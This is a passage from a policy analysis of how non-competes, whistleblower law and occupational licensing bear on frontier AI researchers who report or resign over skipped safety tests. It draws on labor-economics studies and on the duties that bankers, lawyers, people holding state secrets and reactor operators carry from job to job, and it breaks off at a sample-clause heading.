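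The two figures come from different groups, so the comparison is rough. But a large difference would make sense, since a company can't punish someone for a report it doesn't know about.

Retaliation is also hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI denies any connection and gives a different reason, which she disputes. An xAI engineer made a separate allegation of retaliation in June 2026.

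### A former employee learns that a lab skipped a test

Suppose the researcher from the invented case has left a large California lab for a rival. Two months later, a former colleague tells them that the old lab released its newest model without running the biological weapons test it had promised. The researcher signed a confidentiality agreement but did not agree to a nondisparagement term.

The position of someone who reports a skipped safety test depends on where the lab promised to run it. Skipping the test is probably illegal if it was in the framework that SB 53 requires, but probably legal if it was only in a voluntary policy and the lab never claimed to have run it.

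| Whom the researcher tells | Test was in the SB 53 framework | Test was only in a voluntary policy |
|---|---|---|
| The old lab's board or safety officer | Low legal risk, since the information belongs to the lab | Same |
| Their own lawyer | Trade secret immunity applies | Usually safe when seeking legal advice, but the immunity may not apply |
| California's attorney general | Trade secret immunity applies; section 1102.5 may not protect someone who has already left | No clear protection |
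| The SEC | Protection if the lab may have misled investors | Same |
| A member of Congress | Trade secret immunity probably applies | No clear protection |
| The new employer | No protection | No protection |
| A newspaper | No protection | No protection |

Speaking without protection isn't necessarily illegal. The fact that a lab skipped a test may not be a trade secret, because competitors gain little by knowing it. The confidentiality agreement may also not cover what the researcher heard after leaving. But the researcher might have to prove this in an expensive lawsuit, and the colleague who told the researcher may have broken their own agreement.

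If the test was in the framework, section 1102.5 would clearly protect the colleague for reporting the lab to the attorney general, though the colleague might have to spend years in court to use that protection. The researcher has less legal protection but no longer has a job at the lab to lose.

The federal bill would cover the researcher as a former employee, but it might not protect them if only a voluntary policy required the test. The researcher would need a reasonable belief that the lab had failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger, and a skipped test shows only that nobody checked for the danger, not that it exists. A covered employee reporting a catastrophic risk under SB 53 would face the same problem.

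If the researcher had worked in the lab's Paris office, they could report the skipped test to the AI Office as a possible breach of the AI Act. If the authorities took no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases, the researcher could tell a newspaper and still be protected. In California, the researcher's safest way to go public may be to ask the lab whether it ran the test, without revealing what the colleague told them.

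## What do limits on leaving cost, in mobility and in safety?

After Michigan accidentally legalized non-compete agreements in 1985, its inventors became about 20% less likely to change employers than similar inventors in other states. Later research links non-competes to lower pay and fewer inventions, although companies also spend more on research when they can keep their staff. None of this work covers frontier AI researchers or measures the harm to safety. A researcher who can't easily work elsewhere has less power to refuse a dangerous assignment or quit in protest.

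### What happened when states changed their rules

States that enforce non-competes differ from states that don't in many other ways, so we learn little from comparing them directly. Economists get better evidence when one state changes its law, because they can check whether workers there start to behave differently from similar workers elsewhere.

A 1905 law made non-competes void in Michigan. The legislature repealed it in March 1985 as part of a general antitrust reform, apparently without realizing that the repeal would allow non-competes. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, found no mention of non-competes in more than twenty pages of legislative analysis, and a local lawyer told them that nobody had been thinking about them.

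They used patents to follow 98,468 inventors who had worked in Michigan or in other states that didn't enforce non-competes, and counted a job move when an inventor's next patent belonged to a different company. Outside the car industry, the change in the law cut turnover in Michigan by 19.8% relative to the other states. It reduced job moves even more among narrow specialists, probably because only competitors want their skills. Michigan's inventors didn't move less than before, but their job moves leveled off while moves in the other states kept rising. The method misses anyone who stopped patenting.

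Some people got around the restriction by leaving their field. *Regional Technological Dynamism and Noncompete Clauses* (2016) found that Michigan's technical professionals became more likely to switch industries after 1985, and that those who switched earned less.

In July 2015, Hawaii banned non-competes in new contracts at technology businesses. *Locked In?* (Balasubramanian, Chang and colleagues, 2022) compared Hawaii's software and IT workers with workers in the state's other industries and with technology workers in other states. The ban raised mobility by 11% and the pay of new hires by about 4%. Average pay for all technology workers rose by only 0.7%, probably because people already in their jobs kept their old contracts.

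Hawaii is small and remote, so the researchers also followed technology workers in 30 states between 1991 and 2008. Eight years after starting a job in a state with average enforcement of non-competes, a worker had held 8% fewer jobs and earned 4.6% less in total than a similar worker in a state that didn't enforce them.

Oregon's ban of January 2008 covered people at the other end of the labor market. Lipsitz and Starr (2019), in *Low-Wage Workers and the Enforceability of Non-Compete Agreements*, found that it raised hourly workers' wages by 2–3% on average. Writing in ProMarket, they put the gain at 6% after five years and the rise in job moves at 12–18%. Only about 14% of hourly workers sign non-competes. If those workers received the whole gain, their pay rose by

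$$\frac{2\%}{0.14} \approx 14\% \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{3\%}{0.14} \approx 21\%.$$

Lipsitz and Starr think the true figure is lower, because the ban probably also helped people who had never signed a noncompete. They adjusted for the recession that began around the same time, but can't rule out another change that affected only Oregon.

In the broadest study of pay, *The Labor Market Effects of Legal Restrictions on Worker Mobility*, Johnson, Lavetti and Lipsitz (2023) scored how easily employers could enforce non-competes in every state for each year from 1991 to 2014. About 90% of the changes in these scores came from court rulings, which are less likely than new laws to reflect local economic conditions. Going from fairly lenient rules to fairly strict ones (the 25th to the 75th percentile) lowered average earnings by about 2%. Women and non-white workers lost twice as much as white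 men.

They also looked at local labor markets that straddle a state border. When one state changed its rules, pay and job moves also changed across the border, where the law had stayed the same. A non-compete between an employer and an employee therefore also harms other workers.

### Did California's ban help Silicon Valley?

Silicon Valley and the Route 128 corridor outside Boston were once rival centers of the computer industry, but by the 1990s Silicon Valley was far ahead. AnnaLee Saxenian, who wrote a well-known book comparing them, attributed its lead to California's culture. Engineers there changed jobs often and took what they knew with them, while engineers around Boston tended to stay with one large company.

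Gilson (1999), in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts*, argued that the law had shaped the culture. Massachusetts enforced non-competes and California didn't. Anyone can read a published discovery, but tacit knowledge, the skill people gain by working, spreads mainly when they change jobs. All the companies in a region may gain if engineers move freely, yet each would rather keep its own. California's ban, adopted in the 1870s for reasons unrelated to technology, took that choice away from them.

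This story is persuasive, but it compares only two places, which also differed in their universities, investors and products. A later study of the computer industry found unusually frequent job changes in California, but its authors, quoted by Marx and colleagues, had "no direct evidence" that the ban was the cause and thought local culture might be. Boston has since become one of the world's leading centers of biotechnology, although Massachusetts still enforces many non-competes. Gilson also warned that other regions might not succeed simply by copying California's rule.

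Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023), in *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, tested the idea on the same record of legal changes from 1991 to 2014. A typical change that made non-competes easier to enforce reduced patenting, weighted by citations, by 16–18%, and the effect lasted at least ten years. Inventors moved less and people started fewer companies. Patents that built on other companies' work fell twice as much as those that didn't, which is what Gilson's argument predicts.

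Greater secrecy does not seem to explain the fall in patenting, because patenting also fell in pharmaceuticals, where companies patent almost everything, and companies did not report more use of trade secrets. The inventions did not just move to other states either. Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei estimate that patenting in the average field of technology would fall by 23% if every state tightened its rules by the typical amount.

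An economist would normally treat that as a loss. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast to control might welcome it, but the restriction might not slow the leading lab, which could keep its best people and invest more in them.

### The case for restrictions

A company that spends a year training someone loses much of that investment if the person takes the skill to a competitor. If it can prevent this, it has more reason to train people and pay for research. Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei found that companies did increase their research spending when non-competes became easier to enforce, but the extra spending didn't make up for the knowledge that stopped moving between companies.

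Restrictions on leaving can also encourage colleagues to share. Johnson, Lavetti and Lipsitz cite research showing that doctors earn more in states that strictly enforce non-competes. A likely reason is that a medical practice is more willing to refer patients to a new doctor who can't leave and take them.

AI labs face a similar choice about how widely to share results internally. A lab that expects staff to leave for rivals has more reason to limit each project's results to the people working on it. Safety researchers might then be unable to see how colleagues trained a model or what went wrong. Non-competes might make labs more willing to share, which could help safety staff notice problems, but no study of AI labs has tested this.

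In *Our response to the Department for Business and Trade (DBT) working paper* (2026), TheCityUK, which represents Britain's financial industry, opposes both banning non-competes and limiting their length. It argues that a non-compete is often the only way to protect confidential information before someone misuses it. An employer can enforce a confidentiality agreement only after a breach, which is hard to prove, and by then the competitor has the information. The group adds that courts already refuse to enforce unreasonable restrictions, and that long ones may be appropriate for highly paid people who create valuable intellectual property. It would consider special rules for low earners.

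xAI's failed suit against OpenAI supports the point about proof. But a recent experiment suggests that people may leak less than employers fear. Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr (2026), in *Clause and Effect*, worked with two competing finance firms and sent about 14,000 job offers to freelance recruiters. The first firm paid recruiters to screen résumés, which gave them access to confidential material about its candidates and pay. Every contract included a confidentiality agreement. Some had no non-compete, some had one on page seven, and others displayed it prominently. The second firm then offered the recruiters work, and the researchers measured whether they passed on the first firm's secrets.

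Removing the non-compete raised moves to the competitor by 36–52%, but the recruiters leaked no more than before. The result was precise enough to rule out even a small increase in leaks. Few people had considered the restriction when they accepted the job. When it was on page seven of the contract, half of those who opened the contract spent 2.6 seconds or less on that page. The non-compete affected their behavior only after the firm reminded them of it as they finished the job.

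The recruiters had worked for at most one paid hour, and what they knew was worth little. A researcher who remembers the settings of an unreleased frontier model could be worth millions of dollars to a rival. The experiment therefore weakens TheCityUK's argument as it applies to ordinary staff, but doesn't settle whether it holds for AI researchers.

The Competition and Markets Authority, Britain's competition regulator, took a position between these. In its February 2026 response to the Department for Business and Trade, it reported that about 26% of British workers believe they have a non-compete, rising to over 40% in IT and in professional and scientific services. It called non-competes a "blunt form of restriction" and thought confidentiality agreements and paid notice would often serve the same purpose with less harm. It had also heard, including during its research on foundation models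 (the large models that frontier labs build), that access to skilled staff can be a major barrier to growth.

However, the regulator did not recommend a ban for high earners. They can bargain better and more easily afford a few months without pay, and the regulator thought the argument about protecting innovation was more likely to hold for them.

### How well do these results fit AI researchers?

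Only a few thousand people do this work, and they earn far more than almost anyone in these studies. The evidence on pay is also least settled for people like them. Potter, Kurmann and Hobijn (2026), in *The Impact of Non-Competes on Wages and Job Tenure*, used a survey that has followed 8,984 Americans born in the early 1980s. In the four years after a job change, people without a degree who signed a non-compete had slower wage growth than those who didn't, while graduates who signed one had faster growth than other graduates. Johnson, Lavetti and Lipsitz, however, found that wage losses were concentrated among graduates.

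Both findings could be right, since one study measures who signs and the other how strictly courts enforce. But "graduate" covers junior accountants as well as chief scientists, and Potter, Kurmann and Hobijn dropped jobs paying more than $250 an hour, which would exclude some leading AI researchers.

Lost pay is a weak reason to change the law here. If the London researcher who earns £250,000 lost 4%, as new technology workers in Hawaii might have done before the ban, the loss would be £10,000 a year.

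The results on mobility probably carry over better to AI labs. Michigan's inventors were skilled technical staff, and the law reduced moves most among specialists. Frontier researchers are also specialists, and their obvious alternative employers are all competitors. If Michigan's figure applied, a lab that loses 100 researchers a year without non-competes would lose about 80 with them. That difference matters to the lab, but a safety policy that depends on researchers staying would still fail for most of those who want to leave.

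Labs in California can't use non-competes anyway, so the choice is a live one mainly in London.

### Leaving and speaking up

The studies measure jobs, pay and patents because researchers can find data on them. Balan (2021), an economist at the Federal Trade Commission writing in a personal capacity, points out that non-competes may also make it harder to escape an abusive employer, a harm that conventional research doesn't measure. The effect on safety is also hard to measure.

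In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people who are unhappy with an organization can leave it, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Managers have more reason to listen to a complaint if the person making it could leave. The Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank that favors stronger labor standards, makes the same argument about pay and conditions, saying that employers don't have to treat workers as well when they can't take another job in their field.

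Suppose the London researcher's manager says to drop a weapons test, and the researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that refusing will end the job. Without a non-compete, finding a new one would take two months and cost about £42,000 in lost salary. With an unpaid twelve-month non-compete, it would cost £250,000. The expected cost of refusing is then

$$0.3 \times £42{,}000 \approx £12{,}500 \quad \text{or} \quad 0.3 \times £250{,}000 = £75{,}000.$$

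The non-compete makes refusing six times as expensive, although it is unrelated to the test. Paid garden leave would remove most of the financial cost but would still keep the researcher out of the field for a year. Whistleblower protection can take years to enforce, while a researcher with another offer can leave at once.

The freedom to leave also strengthens staff who want to go faster. OpenAI's employees used it in 2023 to bring back Sam Altman, and researchers could use it against a lab that pauses. Free exit checks managers, but it helps safety only if enough hard-to-replace staff care about safety.

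### What outsiders learn from a resignation

A resignation can also warn people outside the lab. Suppose they believe that one lab in five is secretly breaking its safety promises. Each year a safety researcher quits in public at 40% of the labs that break their promises and at 10% of those that keep them. (All these figures are invented.) After such a resignation, the chance that the lab is breaking its promises rises from 20% to

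$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.4}{0.2 \times 0.4 + 0.8 \times 0.1} = 50\%.$$

After a year without a public resignation, the chance that a lab is breaking its promises falls to about 14%. If restrictions on leaving cut public resignations to a quarter of their old level at both promise-keeping and promise-breaking labs, a resignation would be just as alarming, but only 10% of the promise-breaking labs would have one. A year without one would lower the chance only to about 19%, so outsiders would learn almost nothing from it.

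One advantage of making it more expensive to leave is that people who go anyway probably have strong reasons. But this helps only if they are free to explain those reasons and do so clearly. Three researchers who resigned in 2026 differed a lot in how much they explained.

Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, left in February with a two-page letter warning that "the world is in peril". According to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*, he described interconnected crises that went beyond AI and constant pressure "to set aside what matters most". He planned to become "invisible" and study poetry. An outsider would have learned little from the letter about whether Anthropic had broken a commitment.

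That same week Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, announced her resignation in the *New York Times*. Her reason was that OpenAI had begun to put ads in ChatGPT, whose users had told it a great deal about themselves. The company had promised to label the ads and keep them from influencing answers. Hitzig expected the company to abandon those promises because the advertising business would create "strong incentives to override its own rules". Readers could check this prediction against what OpenAI did next.

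Jacob Coxon gave up his unvested shares when he left Anthropic in September. He didn't want to contribute to a race between Anthropic and OpenAI to build systems that people might be unable to control. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. His departure prompted Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, to agree publicly that AI could kill everyone. Hubinger put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. He thought the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for keeping a superintelligent system under control.

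A non-compete probably wouldn't have stopped Sharma, who left for poetry rather than a competing lab. It would have mattered more to someone who wanted to protest and then keep working on AI safety elsewhere. It is also unclear whether any of these resignations changed what a lab did. Tech Brew doubted that employees who "gesture vaguely at existential concerns" and then disappear would slow anyone down. That criticism seems fair to Sharma's letter but less fair to Hitzig's article or Coxon's widely read post.

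### When the cautious people leave

Hirschman also saw how exit could make an organization worse. He noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad even after trucks began to compete with them. The customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained loudest, switched to trucks. The state covered the lost revenue, and the railway's managers faced fewer critics.

An AI lab could go the same way. Suppose 30 of the 100 people who might review a model's release would object to a skipped test. Twenty of them resign over an earlier decision, and the lab replaces them with people of whom only one in ten would object. Twelve potential objectors remain. If the lab picks five reviewers at random, the chance that at least one would object falls from

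$$1 - 0.70^5 \approx 83\% \quad \text{to} \quad 1 - 0.88^5 \approx 47\%.$$

Each resignation may have been principled, and together they made the next skipped test more likely to get through.

A researcher who leaves an AI lab still has to live with the dangers of what it releases, as everyone does, whereas someone who gives up on a bad railway no longer has to ride it. Hirschman thought this gave people a reason to stay and fight inside an organization whose failures would harm them anyway. But he also noted that when officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War stayed in the American government to limit the damage, their colleagues learned to tolerate their objections and ignore them.

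It is hard to say which effect is stronger at AI labs. When Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, they took some of its most safety-minded people with them, yet OpenAI later published its own safety framework. Nobody knows what it would have done if they had stayed. A lab can also lose cautious voices without any resignations. In February 2026, OpenAI dissolved a seven-person team whose job was to keep its work consistent with its mission of benefiting humanity, according to a Platformer report cited by Tech Brew.

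Even if departures make labs less careful, non-competes are a poor remedy. They would keep some cautious researchers in their jobs by making it harder to leave, but that would also make those researchers easier to ignore. A lab that wants to keep them can instead give them real influence over releases, which gives them a reason to stay without weakening their bargaining power.

Where departing staff go also matters. A cautious researcher can still object to skipped tests after moving to another lab, but not after leaving AI altogether. Non-competes discourage moves between labs but leave people free to quit the field, as some of Michigan's technical staff did after 1985.

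## Do other occupations have safety duties that follow the person?

British bankers, American lawyers and people who know US state secrets all have duties that outlast a job. Nuclear reactor operators hold a personal license that ends when they leave the plant, and they need a new one to run another reactor. Frontier AI researchers have nothing comparable. Nobody licenses or registers them, and no regulator can ban them from training models.

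### Bankers in Britain

Britain introduced the Senior Managers and Certification Regime for banks in 2016, after the financial crisis, and had extended it to most regulated financial firms by 2021. Two regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority, run the regime and approve senior managers before they are appointed. Each firm must also certify every year that less senior staff who could seriously harm the firm or its customers are "fit and proper".

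Most employees of these firms, certified or not, must also follow the FCA's *COCON 2 Individual conduct rules*, which require them to act with integrity, to use due skill, care and diligence, and to be open with regulators. Senior managers must also take "reasonable steps" to ensure their part of the business obeys the law. A manager who tried properly but failed hasn't necessarily broken this rule. Similar wording would suit AI researchers, who seldom decide alone whether their company releases a model.

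When a banker changes firms, their record of misconduct goes with them. The FCA's *SYSC 22 Regulatory references* sets out how this works for someone moving from one bank to another:

1. Before certifying the new hire, the new bank must take reasonable steps to get a reference from everyone who has employed them in the past six years.
2. The old bank must disclose whatever it reasonably thinks relevant to whether they are fit and proper. It must go back six years, or further for serious misconduct.
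3. If the old bank later learns something that would have significantly changed the reference, it must tell the new bank. This duty lasts until six years after the person left.

The FCA bans any agreement that limits what a firm can disclose in a reference, so a bank can't promise to keep quiet in exchange for a quick resignation, though an AI lab and a departing researcher can currently make such a deal.

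A bad reference can end a career, so employers could use one to punish someone who had reported them. The rules offer some protection, because a bank that alleges misconduct by a former employee needs reasonable grounds for believing it happened, and must normally have given the person a chance to respond.

The system weakens when people leave British finance. A banker who joins an AI lab is no longer under the conduct rules. If they return to banking within six years, the bank has to ask the lab for a reference, but the lab has no duty under these rules to give one. Local law may prevent foreign employers from answering. In HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), firms complained that references from abroad were hard to get.

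### Banning a banker

Regulators can also ban someone from the industry. Under *Part V Performance of Regulated Activities* of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the FCA may issue a prohibition order against anyone it considers unfit. The order can cover a single type of work or every regulated activity. Breaking it is a crime punishable by a fine, and firms must take reasonable care not to give anyone work that an order bans them from doing.

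The FCA decided to ban Jes Staley from senior roles in finance after he had left his job as chief executive of Barclays. He had approved a letter that misled the regulator about his friendship with Jeffrey Epstein. A tribunal upheld the ban in June 2025 and fined him £1.1 million, according to the FCA's *Upper Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban* (2025). The ban applies at every regulated firm in Britain, even if a firm wants to hire him.

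It doesn't by itself stop him from running a bank in another country, but regulators can take account of each other's decisions. The FCA's *ENFG 5 Prohibition orders and withdrawal of approval* lists foreign regulators' sanctions among the factors the FCA considers before banning someone.

### Why Britain is loosening the rules

The British government wants to halve the regime's burden on firms and plans to remove certification from the statute. Firms told HM Treasury that they carry out thousands of assessments every year and that the certificate has become a formality. Several also said that personal accountability puts off foreign recruits, particularly Americans. A small minority defended certification, saying it makes staff below the top level feel responsible for what they do.

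On October 22, 2026, the regulators proposed ending formal certification for about 139,000 people. Firms would still have to check that these staff were suitable. For some senior posts, firms would notify the regulators of an appointment instead of waiting for approval. EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) reports that the FCA expects the changes to save firms £229.9 million a year, about 53% of the regime's cost to them. The FCA accepts that regulators could have less information and fewer ways to prevent harm. Lawyers warned that the notification plan could let in "bad apples", according to Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples*.

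The changes depend on a bill that was before the House of Commons in late November. Conduct rules and prohibition orders don't rely on certificates, so they can continue without them. References are more at risk, because for most of these staff a firm's duty to get one arises when it issues a certificate. The regulators will have to attach that duty to something else if they want new employers to keep learning about these people's past misconduct.

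### Lawyers keep secrets without non-competes

American lawyers must keep their clients' secrets after they change jobs, but law firms can't use non-competes to stop them from leaving. States adopt their own versions of the American Bar Association's model rules, and state courts can suspend or disbar lawyers who break them.

ABA Model Rule 1.9 bars a lawyer from revealing a former client's confidential information or using it against them. The lawyer also can't take the other side in the same matter, or a closely related one, without the former client's written consent. Legal Ethics Texas' *Texas Disciplinary Rules of Professional Conduct* gives the example of a lawyer who drafted a contract for one client and later can't try to cancel it for another. These duties still apply if the lawyer moves to a new firm. The ABA's commentary, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers’ Duty of Confidentiality,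 Part V*, refers to "a continuing duty to preserve confidentiality" after such a move.

Model Rule 5.6 forbids lawyers to offer or sign agreements that restrict a lawyer's right to practice after leaving a firm, except in connection with retirement benefits. Kansas Courts' *Rule 5.6 Restrictions on Right to Practice* explains that such agreements limit lawyers' autonomy and clients' freedom to choose a lawyer. Indiana's Supreme Court publicly reprimanded a lawyer for breaking the state's version of the rule, according to The Law for Lawyers Today's *restricting right to practice*.

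The rule also protects in-house lawyers. In an opinion listed in the Illinois State Bar Association's *Read Illinois Rule of Professional Conduct 5.6 Restrictions on Right to Practice*, the association concluded that a non-compete for an in-house lawyer breaks the state's rules. An AI lab with an office in Illinois could therefore ask its researchers there to sign a non-compete, but not its in-house lawyers.

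This weakens TheCityUK's argument that a non-compete is often the only way to protect confidential information, since lawyers know about unannounced mergers and clients' crimes, and their profession manages without non-competes. But a lawyer who leaks a secret can lose the right to practice anywhere in the state, while a researcher who leaks one usually risks a lawsuit from the old lab and can keep working.

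When a lawyer changes firms, the new firm may have to keep them off a case, or turn the case down, because of whom they used to represent. This limit is still much milder than a year at home. An AI lab that hires a rival's researcher could likewise keep them off the projects where the rival's secrets would be most useful, although this would be difficult at a lab where nearly everyone works on the same model.

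Two other ABA rules would be useful in AI. Under Model Rule 5.2, lawyers remain responsible for their own conduct when they act on someone else's instructions, although a junior lawyer may follow a supervisor's reasonable answer to a debatable question. Model Rule 1.6 lets lawyers reveal a current or former client's confidential information to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury. AI labs' confidentiality agreements could contain the same exception, though a researcher might find it hard to show that a death was reasonably certain.

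A lawyer who moves to another state generally needs that state's permission to practice there. States share disciplinary records through an American Bar Association database and usually impose the same penalty that another state has imposed. A lawyer who leaves the profession still owes former clients confidentiality, but disbarment is no longer much of a deterrent. Other countries license lawyers under their own rules.

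### People who know state secrets

Roughly four million people hold American security clearances. Each signs a lifelong agreement not to reveal classified information, and revealing some kinds of secrets is also a crime. CIA staff and others with especially sensitive access must submit what they write about intelligence to the government for prepublication review, even decades after leaving.

Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, skipped the review when he published *Decent Interval*, a critical account of the American withdrawal from Saigon. The government didn't claim in court that the book revealed any classified information. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court still ruled against him, six to three, without hearing oral argument. It held that he had broken a duty of trust as well as a contract, and ordered him to hand over everything he had earned from the book.

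Moving abroad doesn't end the obligation. Edward Snowden, who leaked documents from the National Security Agency, was living in Russia when he published his memoir without the required review in 2019. An American court later awarded the government more than $5 million of his earnings from the book and speeches. The government could pursue money that passed through American companies even though it couldn't bring him back to the United States.

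For decades, the secrecy rules barely addressed whom former spies could work for. That changed after Reuters revealed in 2019 that former American intelligence staff had helped the United Arab Emirates hack its critics and rivals. Three of them agreed in 2021 to pay about $1.7 million to avoid prosecution. Congress then barred people who leave certain sensitive intelligence posts from doing security or intelligence work for any foreign government for 30 months, unless they get a waiver. For governments such as China's and Russia's, the ban is permanent. People covered by the law must also report such work for several years, and they can go to prison for breaking the ban.

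This restriction is better designed than a non-compete. It depends on the new employer and the work, so a former analyst can still join almost any private company. A government could write a similar rule for AI researchers who know how to build the most dangerous systems. The government would have to decide which labs were off limits, which is harder than listing hostile countries.

Prepublication review makes it harder for the public to hear from people who know how the government works. Mark Fallon, a former Navy investigator, wrote a book criticizing the torture of prisoners after the September 11 attacks. The Defense Department took nearly eight months to review it and demanded more than a hundred deletions. Fallon and four other former officials challenged the review system in *Edgar v. Haines* (2021), but a federal appeals court upheld it. Jack Goldsmith and Oona Hathaway, law professors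 who had both worked for the Defense Department, called the system "broken" in the *Washington Post* in 2015. The system probably also deters some former officials from writing anything critical, though nobody can count how many.

An AI lab with the same power could delay a former employee's warning until after it had released the model. A court probably wouldn't enforce such a rule for a lab, since the *Snepp* decision relied heavily on national security. But that could change if the government began to treat frontier labs' work as a state secret.

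### Nuclear reactor operators

Only people licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and trainees under supervision, may work the controls of an American nuclear power plant. Candidates for a license must pass a medical check, a written exam and a practical test, usually after more than a year of training. Licensed operators must follow the plant's approved procedures and work a minimum number of shifts every quarter to keep their license active.

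The duties are personal, so the NRC can penalize an operator as well as the company. In 1987 it shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. It fined the company $1.25 million and fined more than 30 operators $500 to $1,000 each.

A reactor operator's license names the facility where its holder may work. It expires after six years, or sooner if the operator leaves the company. Someone who moves to another plant has to apply again, because reactors differ and knowing one control room is little help in another. The NRC can waive part of the exam for people with recent experience at a similar reactor.

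Nuclear operators' licenses don't follow them to a new job, but this causes no safety problem, because every other American nuclear plant needs licensed operators too. If an operator goes to work at a coal plant, the nuclear duties end, but the new job carries no nuclear danger. An operator who moves to another country comes under that country's system. In Britain, for example, the company that runs a plant authorizes its own operators under the terms of its site license.

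A bad record can still follow an operator between American plants. The NRC can ban people from nuclear work for deliberate misconduct, and it requires plants to share information about workers they have refused access.

### What makes a duty follow a person

These systems rely on different combinations of a public body that enforces the duty, a defined standard of conduct, a register or shared record, and control over who may do the work.

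| Occupation | Public enforcer | Standard of conduct | Register or record | Control of entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British bankers | FCA and Prudential Regulation Authority | Personal conduct rules | Public register and references | Regulators approve senior managers; firms check others |
| American lawyers | State courts | Professional rules | State rolls and shared discipline records | State license |
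| People with US state secrets | Justice Department | Secrecy, and limits on some foreign work | Clearance records | Covers access to secrets, but few later jobs |
| American reactor operators | NRC | License conditions and plant procedures | NRC records and shared access data | A license for each plant |
| Frontier AI researchers | None for personal safety duties | None | None | None |

Control of entry is probably the most powerful of these, because it gives the next employer a reason to care. A bank breaks the law if it hires a banned trader, but a lab takes no such risk when it hires a researcher who faked safety tests at another lab, and it may never learn about the faked tests.

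A public enforcer matters because a former employer may ignore a breach or accept money to waive the duty, whereas a banker can't pay to have a prohibition order lifted.

The duty to protect state secrets is a partial exception. It lasts for life, even though the government controls few of the jobs that people take afterwards. But it is mostly a duty to keep quiet, and someone who breaks it by publishing a book creates public evidence of the breach. A researcher who skips a weapons test inside a private lab leaves no public evidence, so enforcing a safety duty would also require inspectors or whistleblowers.

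AI comes closest to having a public enforcer. California's attorney general, who already enforces SB 53 against companies, could in principle enforce personal duties if the legislature created them. A register would also be manageable, since only a few thousand people do frontier research. Suppose it covered 5,000 of them and cost as much per person as the FCA expects firms to save from its reforms. The annual cost would be

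$$\frac{£229.9 \text{ million}}{139{,}000} \times 5{,}000 \approx £8.3 \text{ million}.$$

This leaves out the cost of setting up a regulator, and the FCA's figure includes savings on senior managers, so it is only a rough guide. Still, the large labs could easily afford it.

The standard of conduct is harder to set because nobody has agreed what a careful AI researcher must do, and labs disagree about which capabilities are dangerous enough to justify stopping. A regulator could begin with duties that don't depend on settling these questions, such as not falsifying test results and being open with officials. It could also require senior researchers to take reasonable steps to see that their company keeps its published promises, though this rule would have no effect at a start-up that hadn't made any.

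### Proposals to license AI developers

The best-known proposals would license companies. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate committee that he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the license away. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license companies that develop advanced general-purpose models. Congress didn't adopt the idea, and Altman became less supportive of it. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI.

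A company license would ease the exit problem as reactor licensing does, by imposing rules at each place a researcher might go. If the licensing threshold depended on computing power, the license would cover a new lab with $2 billion and no revenue, to which most of SB 53 wouldn't apply. But a company license wouldn't stop a licensed lab from hiring someone who had faked tests elsewhere.

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), law professor Chinmayi Sharma proposes licensing AI engineers, who she argues currently serve companies that put profit ahead of safety. Engineers would need a license to build commercial AI products, and their profession would write technical standards and discipline members who broke them. An engineer told to skip a test could then reply that they might lose their license for doing so, and the company couldn't find a less scrupulous replacement, because every replacement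 would need a license too. BCS, the British professional body for computing, similarly proposed in 2024 that everyone in a high-stakes AI role be a registered professional. BCS runs such a register, so it would gain members under its proposal.

Attempts to license software engineers have had little success. The Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society, opposed licensing them in 1999 on the grounds that too little was known to define competent practice. American engineering boards introduced a licensing exam for software engineers in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. Few employers required the license, so few engineers had any reason to get one. This counts against voluntary licensing more than against Sharma's version, but the association's objection applies to both. Frontier AI changes faster than ordinary software did, so an exam could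 soon be out of date.

Licensing can also protect established companies. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that strict licensing of models would concentrate power in the few organizations allowed to build them. Licensing people could do the same if staff at the leading labs write the exam. A licensing board could also punish critics, for instance by treating it as professional misconduct to publish an alarming test result. In the United States, a law restricting who may write AI software would probably face a free speech challenge, because courts have treated computer code as speech.

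How much licensing affects job moves depends on how the license is designed. In *Is Occupational Licensing a Barrier to Interstate Migration?* (2020), Janna Johnson and Morris Kleiner found that people whose occupations have state-specific exams moved between states about 7% less often than others. They found no such effect where the exam was national. A single license that every lab recognized might therefore restrict researchers far less than the non-competes some of them now sign in London.

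A national licensing system for AI researchers would still apply only within that country unless other countries recognized its penalties. A researcher who lost an American license could move to a country that didn't require one, and a rich investor could build a lab there to employ them. American states largely solved this problem for lawyers by matching each other's penalties. Countries with frontier labs, including the United States and China, would have to do the same for AI researchers, and each would have to turn away skilled people whom the others had banned.

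## Could a contract or a pledge make a safety duty follow a researcher?

A lab could ask its researchers to promise that, after they leave, they won't help a careless company build a frontier model. A California court would probably refuse to enforce that promise. An English court might enforce it for a year or so, but the old lab would then be deciding whether a competitor was safe enough. A safety duty has a better chance in the contracts that researchers sign with their next employer or that founders sign with their investors.

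### A sample clause

No frontier lab appears to use a clause like this one, which is only an illustration:

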